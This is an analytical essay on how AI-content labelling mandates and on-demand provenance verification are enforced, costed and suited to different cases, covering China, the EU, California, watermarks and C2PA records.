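China has by far the longest record of enforcement. On 28 April 2026, Reuters reported that the Cyberspace Administration had ordered three ByteDance products to comply with the labelling rules: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina's Chinese name). China Daily adds that local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Neither report gives the amount of any fine.

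The Chinese authorities also run broad campaigns that cover labelling among other subjects. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one such campaign had removed 5.61 million items and led to action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by September. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency HKCNA, shows that these totals cover only the campaign's second phase. The first, which began in April, removed over 6 million items and dealt with 26,000 accounts. The targets included impersonation, violent content and harm to children, so the totals don't show how many items lacked a label. An HKCNA headline gives a narrower figure of 13,421 accounts in a drive against false information without AI labels.

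Even millions of removals are few compared with what people post. An earlier campaign cleared 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, which OCPL compares with the 130 million videos people upload each day. The campaign's two-month total is less than 1% of that daily number.

The police handle individual cases, usually for spreading false information rather than for omitting a label. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 such cases. One man posted an AI-made video of a car crash on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Another claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

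As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority in the EU seems to have made public a fine or formal decision under Article 50. This is little evidence of how strict regulators will be, because the duties are only four months old, generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and an investigation may run for months before anyone announces it.

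No action under California's AI Transparency Act seems to have become public, though the state's Attorney General has acted on other AI issues. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) concerns incidents involving OpenAI's models, including one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In November he sued OpenAI, and his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the complaint as one about missing safeguards and misleading the public.

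He could easily find a case. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* presents the August census, in which seven of 13 companies appeared to have no public detector of their own. Some of them may have had a defence since September, because the revised act accepts third-party tools and ends earlier lawsuits over conduct it now allows.

According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), private individuals cannot sue under the act. This spares AI companies the many private claims that Proposition 65 produced, but it leaves enforcement to offices with many other priorities.

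California does not appear to have budgeted much for enforcing SB 1000. The state's Department of Justice told the Senate that it expected no significant cost from the bill. The committee that analysed the bill estimated that staff for an eight-hour court day would cost about $10,500, but it could not predict the number of cases. These estimates date from May, and the final act also requires the Attorney General to set up a way for companies to report licensees, so the cost may be a little higher.

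### What a regulator must prove

A regulator can test a company's marks and verification tool without the company's help. An official generates some pictures, looks for the marks, submits the files to the tool and records the results. Indicator ran 243 tests, or about 40 for each of the six tools it found. At that rate, and at five minutes a test, checking 300 providers would take about 1,000 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person.

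Finding the providers may be harder than testing them. Indicator called the number of providers that must comply "large and a little fuzzy" before California removed its threshold of a million users. Enforcing some requirements also takes expert evidence, because a company accused of using a weak watermark can argue that nothing stronger was technically feasible.

To penalise the person who posted the flood clip, a regulator in the EU has to prove much more, and the work covers only that one post. It must show that AI made or altered the clip, even though the mark may be gone. It must also show that the clip resembles a real place and would falsely appear authentic, a question on which even trained auditors sometimes disagreed. Then it must identify the person behind the account and show that they used the generator professionally, because private users and people who merely repost are exempt.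 If the poster calls the clip satire, the regulator must also consider that.

Based on California's court figure, a hundred five-day cases against generators would cost roughly $5.25 million in court staff, the same as a thousand half-day cases against individual posters. The cases against generators could change how most popular generators mark every file they produce, while those against posters would cover a tiny fraction of the deepfakes on one platform.

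Labelling isn't always harder to enforce than on-demand verification. When the law requires a platform to show a label on marked files, a regulator can upload marked files and see whether labels appear, as the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers did with 59 uploads. This is about as easy as testing a detector, so the cost of enforcement depends less on the approach than on whether the duty falls on a company or on each poster. In China, the Cyberspace Administration mainly pursues companies, while the police pursue individuals.

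Duties to find unmarked content are hard to enforce even when they fall on platforms. China requires platforms to label content that they suspect is AI-generated, but OCPL found no binding standard for how accurate their detection must be. The EU's code mentions error rates and false positives without setting numerical limits. A regulator that finds 50 unlabelled fakes on a platform therefore cannot easily tell whether the platform broke the rule or did as well as anyone could. If the regulator punishes every miss, the platform can protect itself by making its classifier more sensitive, but then more photographers and artists will find AI labels on work they made themselves.

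## Which people and which harms does each approach serve?

A label or a check is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in time to act on it. That depends on who needs the information, whether they have a reason and the time to look for it, whether the content's maker would cooperate, and what a missing mark means. These vary so much that a rule designed for one situation can be useless in another.

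### Five cases

Suppose an account posts an AI-made video of a missile hitting an apartment block. Everyone who sees it needs to know that it is AI-made, but few will check, because people who believe the video see no reason to and people who doubt it can keep scrolling. The poster won't label it, but the platform can if the generator left a mark. Some posters will be careless enough to leave the mark in place, perhaps including those who post war clips for advertising income. But Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* expects attackers with a state's resources to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies use the best versions of all three, so a missing mark on a war video is almost no evidence that the video is real.

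A duty editor who receives a picture of a broken river wall has a reason to check it, half an hour to do so and a sender she can question. Most senders want her to believe them and will supply the original file. She still can't infer much from a missing provenance record, because most phones don't sign ordinary photographs. WITNESS warned in 2025 that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

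Some honest senders have good reason to hide their identity. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to prove a link to a news agency without giving their name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, in case a government forces it to. One cryptographic design that could help is a ring signature, which lets anyone confirm that one of a known set of key holders signed a file without revealing which one.

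In the third case, a criminal clones a man's voice and phones his mother to ask for money. She needs to know whether the voice is real within the minute or two that the call lasts, and she has no file to upload. A phone line carries no metadata, and its narrow sound range may weaken a watermark. Google had watermarked 60,000 years of audio by May (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*), but a criminal can choose a voice tool that adds no watermark. Her best defence is to hang up and ring her son's usual number, which also works against a human impersonator.

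A spoken notice is more useful when the caller is honest. *In Transparency We Trust?*, a Mozilla Foundation report by Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), describes audio labels as particularly suitable for chatbots that sound human. A bank that runs such a chatbot is likely to comply with a labelling rule, because customers and regulators know where to find it.

An insurer's claims handler can check every damage photo automatically and withhold payment until the claimant sends more evidence. As an invented example, if 20 of every 1,000 claims contained an AI-made photo and each of those claims asked for $2,000, tools that recognised half of the fakes would expose $20,000 of fraud. The checks would cost $10, at the one cent each assumed earlier. The insurer can tolerate missing half of the fakes because it would otherwise have paid all of those claims, but an editor who published half of the fakes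 she received would soon lose readers.

The insurer would be unwise to reject every marked photo. If 5% of the 980 honest claimants had sharpened a picture or removed a passer-by with an AI tool that left a mark, 49 of the 59 marked photos would come from honest people. A mark should prompt a request for the original or a visit to the property. Even at $50 each, the follow-ups would cost about $3,000.

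Unlike the editor, an insurer can make a missing mark informative by requiring claimants to take photos in its own app, which would sign them. A claimant could still photograph a screen, though, and Microsoft's researchers think an ordinary offline device cannot provide high-confidence records without secure hardware. Golaszewski and colleagues found that signed files can stop validating within months, so an insurer should store the result of its first check in case the claimant sues two years later.

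Finally, suppose a cosmetics company advertises a face cream with an AI-generated model. Shoppers have little reason to check, but the company is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, so it is more likely to obey a labelling law than the war-video poster or the voice scammer. Online influencers' poor disclosure record suggests the law would work less well on small creators paid to promote products. Where a labelling law applies and regulators enforce it, a missing label is some evidence that the model is real.

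Hidden marks could help enforce the rule on advertisements. A performers' union could check an unlabelled advertisement and report the advertiser if it found an AI mark. A New York bill would make such checks easier by requiring AI companies to attach metadata and platforms to preserve it. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford, listed the bill as pending in May.

| Case | Who needs to know | Will they check? | Will the maker cooperate? | What a missing mark means | What helps most |
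|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War video in a feed** | Everyone who sees it | Hardly ever | No, but some leave marks by accident | Almost nothing | A label that the platform adds automatically |
| **Photograph sent to a newsroom** | The editor | Yes | Usually, unless the sender needs anonymity | Very little | On-demand verification, with ordinary reporting |
| **Cloned voice on a call** | The person who answers | They have no file and no time | No | Nothing | Ringing back on a known number |
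| **Damage photo in a claim** | The claims handler | Yes, with software | Honest claimants will | Little, unless the insurer requires signed photos | On-demand verification |
| **AI-made advertisement** | Shoppers and performers | Shoppers rarely, unions perhaps | Usually, if the company is easy to trace | Some evidence, if a law requires labels | Mandatory labelling |

### What the advocates want

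Much of the dispute over labelling arises because advocates have different cases in mind. Supporters of mandates think mainly of people who see a fake and don't suspect it. In June, Senator Mark Warner's office announced a federal bill that would require visible and machine-readable disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio (*Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen said that Americans "shouldn't have to play detective" whenever they open a text or watch a video.

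On-demand verification relies on people to check, which is a serious weakness because better fakes arouse less suspicion. If 10% of viewers suspect a crude fake, 1% suspect a convincing one, and a fifth of suspicious viewers check, then 2% of all viewers check the crude fake and 0.2% check the convincing one.

But the senators' examples include an AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which triggered a stock market dip in May 2023, and scam calls that imitate a relative's voice. People who make such fakes would ignore a duty to label them. The bill partly addresses this by putting duties on AI developers and large platforms, so it could still catch deceivers who use a mainstream generator and don't remove its mark. It would do more for its supporters in the creative industries, such as the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A label saying that AI wrote a book helps readers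 who want a human author, provided that the publisher complies.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes labelling mandates. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue that people who want to deceive can remove marks or use open models, and that humans make harmful content too. They would encourage voluntary C2PA records on all content, whether a person or an AI made it.

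Lisinska and Castro argue that removing a mark would do less harm in a system that marks trustworthy content than in one that marks suspicious content. Viewers may believe a harmful fake if someone strips its AI label, but Lisinska and Castro think little harm follows when someone strips the provenance record from a genuine government photograph, because viewers only lose some reassurance.

This holds only while unmarked content remains normal. Microsoft's researchers expect that as people get used to seeing provenance information, they may distrust content that lacks it. People would then be less likely to believe a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone that doesn't record provenance, especially if the government responsible called the footage fake.

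Voluntary adoption is also hard for AI companies to sustain, because disclosure may put customers off. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it might reduce use. OpenAI began marking text in the EU only when the law required it. Voluntary provenance is more promising for publishers who want people to trust them. The UK's Government Communications service began a trial of Content Credentials on some official content in October 2026, a step Lisinska and Castro had recommended for governments.

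The centre does not seem to have revised its position. ITIF's *China Mandates Labels for All AI-Generated Content in Fresh Push Against Fraud* (2025) only notes that a newspaper cited the centre's work on labelling mandates when China announced its rules.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh agree with Lisinska and Castro that visible labels are weak, but they want compulsory requirements. In an exercise they call "purely subjective", they rated visible and audible disclosure "low" and machine-readable methods "fair" for reducing the harms of undisclosed AI content. Their main objections were that deceivers can avoid or remove labels and that labels leave an overloaded public to protect itself.

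This second objection supports software that checks content where people create and distribute it, as Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh recommend. It doesn't support a tool that each viewer must open, because on-demand verification leaves even more to the public. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also accept that labels suit social media and that hidden marks alone would not work there. Mozilla does not seem to have updated the ratings, although shared detectors have made machine-readable marks somewhat more useful since early 2024.

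WITNESS is most concerned with people who film abuses and need others to believe them. In July, WITNESS (2026) welcomed the EU's code of practice, which it helped draft, but criticised it for requiring only a "made by AI" flag. WITNESS wants a compulsory, privacy-preserving record of where content came from and what changed. In August it supported California's SB 1000 but asked for amendments.

The organisation also argues for a "right to remain unverified". WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes a study the organisation published in July of seven scenarios in which provenance records could help someone identify or track people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length one scenario in which a documentary maker registers her editing software under her name. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file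 she exports. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, her name is attached to the file.

Removing names does not always hide who made a video. In another scenario, a human rights organisation signs its ordinary videos publicly and sends footage from a war zone without its name. Both carry the signature of the same editing tool, and a hostile government can guess who filmed the war footage because few people in the region use that tool. This risk is a reason not to make detailed records compulsory for everyone. WITNESS's demand is easier to defend when it covers AI generators, whose records can describe the software without identifying the user, than when a government extends it to cameras and editing tools.

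### Labels about process and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how a picture was made. A harm label, such as "misleading", warns that the picture may leave viewers with a false belief. Wittenberg and colleagues found that adding a harm label lowers belief further. However, software cannot apply one from a mark alone, because somebody has to compare the picture with the claim attached to it.

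That extra work lets a harm label cover deceptions that involve no AI, such as real footage of an older war. Lisinska and Castro would likewise require political campaigns to disclose deceptive media that they knowingly distribute, however it was made. But somebody must decide what counts as deceptive, and a government with that power can misuse it against its critics. Disputes over whether AI generated a picture are usually narrower.

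Speed also affects how much good each approach does. Suppose 100 misleading posts about a war are shared equally often, and 40 of them contain AI-made pictures while the rest reuse real footage. If a platform labels a third of the AI pictures on upload, its process labels cover about 13% of all shares. If fact-checkers reach 20 of the 100 posts after three-quarters of their shares, the warnings cover 5%. Even if each warning is twice as effective as a process label, the process labels do slightly more good.

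Fact-checkers can reverse this by choosing popular posts. If their 20 posts account for 60% of the sharing, the warnings cover 15% of the sharing and do more than twice as much good as the process labels. A platform could therefore add a process label immediately and a harm label once someone has checked the claim. The two labels should look different, because people often miss new words in a label that looks familiar.

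Platforms can also issue a harm label unintentionally, because viewers read "deepfake" and "manipulated" as accusations of deception. For the advertisement with an AI-generated model, the label "AI-generated" gives shoppers the information they need without implying that the company lied about the cream.

### Mark everything, check every file, display some results

The two approaches can work together. AI companies would mark everything they generate, platforms would check every upload, and viewers would see a notice only where it mattered. On-demand tools would read the same marks, so editors and insurers could still examine the full record.

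The check could follow the order that Microsoft's researchers propose. Software first looks for a signed record and tests whether its hash matches the file. If the record is missing, it looks for a watermark that points to a copy of the record in a database, and compares that copy's hash with the file. The researchers examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence, all through one of these two routes.

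One recommendation is to show the public high-confidence results by default and give weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would help against people who discredit a genuine photograph by running it through an AI tool. If somebody used one to erase a small patch of sky from a picture of a missile strike, a tool that recovered the picture's full record could show viewers the original and the edited area, so they would see that the missile was in the original.

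This caution would leave many altered copies without a notice, because compression breaks the hash match even when the watermark survives. A fake missile strike that reached Instagram through another app could therefore lose its label even though the platform had good evidence of AI use. Microsoft's researchers allow weaker results to be shown if the display clearly separates them from strong ones. A tentative notice such as "may contain AI-generated material" seems better than no notice for a realistic video that is spreading quickly, but propagandists could then cast doubt on genuine footage by adding a watermark to it.

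Confidence in a result doesn't determine whether viewers need to see it. A weak result on a war video may matter much more than a strong one on a cartoon cat. Platforms could display notices on realistic scenes of people and events, keep the rest behind a click, and send uncertain cases to human reviewers only once they become popular. If 1% of a million marked uploads passed 10,000 views, reviewing those 10,000 posts for one minute each would take about 167 hours. Each uncertain post would still get its first 10,000 views before anyone reviewed it.

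Whoever runs the check for a mark decides whether people have to ask for the result or see it automatically. According to Techlicious, people using Chrome on a computer can right-click an image to ask whether AI made it. This is on-demand verification, because someone has to suspect the image first. If Chrome checked every image on a page and displayed the results, it would also inform people who had never heard of the watermark. Similarly, Jetstream reports that Instagram will automatically recognise and label photographs taken with Google's Pixel camera app.

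Platforms are better placed than browsers to check files for AI-generated content. A platform already has the file and needs to check it only once. A browser that sent every image to a detector would give the detector's owner a record of what each person looked at. WITNESS warns that some provenance checks can log a viewer's IP address, location and time.

Building the detector into the browser would protect privacy but help attackers. In an oracle attack, someone submits a marked file, changes it slightly, submits it again and keeps whatever changes weaken the detection. A public website can limit the number of attempts, but this is harder when the detector runs on the attacker's own computer. Microsoft's researchers recommend that companies add protections, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys, before making any watermark detector public.

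Platforms largely control what ordinary viewers learn about a file's origin. They choose which marks to read, how certain to be before showing a notice, where to put it and whether to preserve the mark for the next person. A law that requires AI companies to mark files but leaves these choices to platforms may help editors and insurers while doing little for ordinary viewers.

Requiring platforms to display provenance also creates a risk if they treat all metadata alike. Microsoft's researchers warn that California's display requirement could lead platforms to show unsigned camera data, which anyone can edit. A propagandist could change the date on a genuine photograph of an attack so that it seemed to come from an earlier war. Platforms should make clear whether a date comes from a signed record or an editable field.

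### Fakes that carry no mark

The combined design would still miss unmarked content from people who intend to deceive. Suppose 1,000 AI-made war videos appear on a platform, 600 from generators that mark their output and 400 from tools that don't. If the platform recognises 60% of the marked videos, 640 videos go unlabelled. If it recognises 90%, 460 still go unlabelled, including all 400 unmarked videos, which probably include the most carefully planned deceptions.

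WITNESS wants developers of open models to mark the models' output too, which would cover people who use such a model unchanged. Santos and Castellanos (2026), who work for WITNESS, acknowledge in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* that regulators cannot enforce marking once people have the model and can remove that feature. They also criticise the EU's exemption for personal use.

Platforms can use classifiers on unmarked videos and fact-checkers can examine the claims, but neither will catch everything. For fake intimate images, even a perfect label would do little, because the person pictured suffers whether or not viewers know the image is fake. People also often make and share these images privately, where a platform's public labels never appear. Santos and Castellanos point to laws that let victims have such images removed, including the EU's Digital Services Act and its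 directive on violence against women.
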